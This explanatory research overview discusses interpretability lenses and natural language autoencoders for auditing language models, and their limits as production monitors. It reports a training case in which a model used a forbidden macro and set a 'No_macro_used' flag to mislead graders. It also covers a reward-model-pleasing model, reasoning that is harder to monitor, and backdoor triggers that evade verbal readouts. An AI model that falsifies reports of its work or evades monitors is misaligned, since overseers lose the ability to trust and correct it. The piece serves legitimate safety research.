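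Those failures are expected, given the limits of a token list. The word "Russian" in a readout doesn't convey the important claim, that the model believes an English-speaking user is really a Russian speaker, because that claim relates the user, the message and a second language. Reward hacking often involves similar relations. In a training transcript from Claude Mythos Preview, the model was told not to use macros, used one anyway, and set a variable called "No_macro_used" to true. The autoencoder's descriptions presented the variable as a way to mislead whoever graded the task. A list containing "fake" and "test" could suggest this, but it would not show who was deceiving whom.

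The comparison favours one of the methods being compared, because its ground truth came from that method. The method gets credit for reproducing its own findings, and anything true that only another method reveals doesn't count. For example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had originally diagnosed the language switching with their autoencoder. The faulty training data independently confirmed this diagnosis, so the lens probably did miss something real, but other claims may lack such support.

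With only 18 claims, each one accounts for more than five percentage points, and six transcripts can't represent the range of what an auditor might investigate. The results support trying the low-compute lens first, but they don't show how often it would be enough.

An AI agent's audit of the model that pleases reward models is a fairer test in one respect, because the researchers who built the model knew its goal. The agent found the goal with a natural language autoencoder, while adding a sparse autoencoder didn't reliably help in any setup. The sparse autoencoder revealed features for single habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea that connected them. The natural language autoencoder did not significantly increase the number of individual habits the agent found, so it mainly helped explain habits the agent had already noticed.

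### Text readouts as production monitors

Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that translating internal activity into text is proving tractable, and that Anthropic already runs monitors in production based on such tools. These tools aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

The team has moved away from trying to explain neural networks completely and towards safety work that could be useful within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that it expects models' written reasoning to become less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

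A production monitor can describe only some tokens, since generating a paragraph for every token would take far more compute than the conversation itself. A lens that needs little compute could select those tokens, but the monitor would then miss whatever the lens misses.

Some information may also be impossible to put into words at all. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that a model with a backdoor may be unable to state its trigger even when other techniques can detect it. They did not have this problem in their audits, but they are unsure whether their method would find safety-relevant information stored this way.
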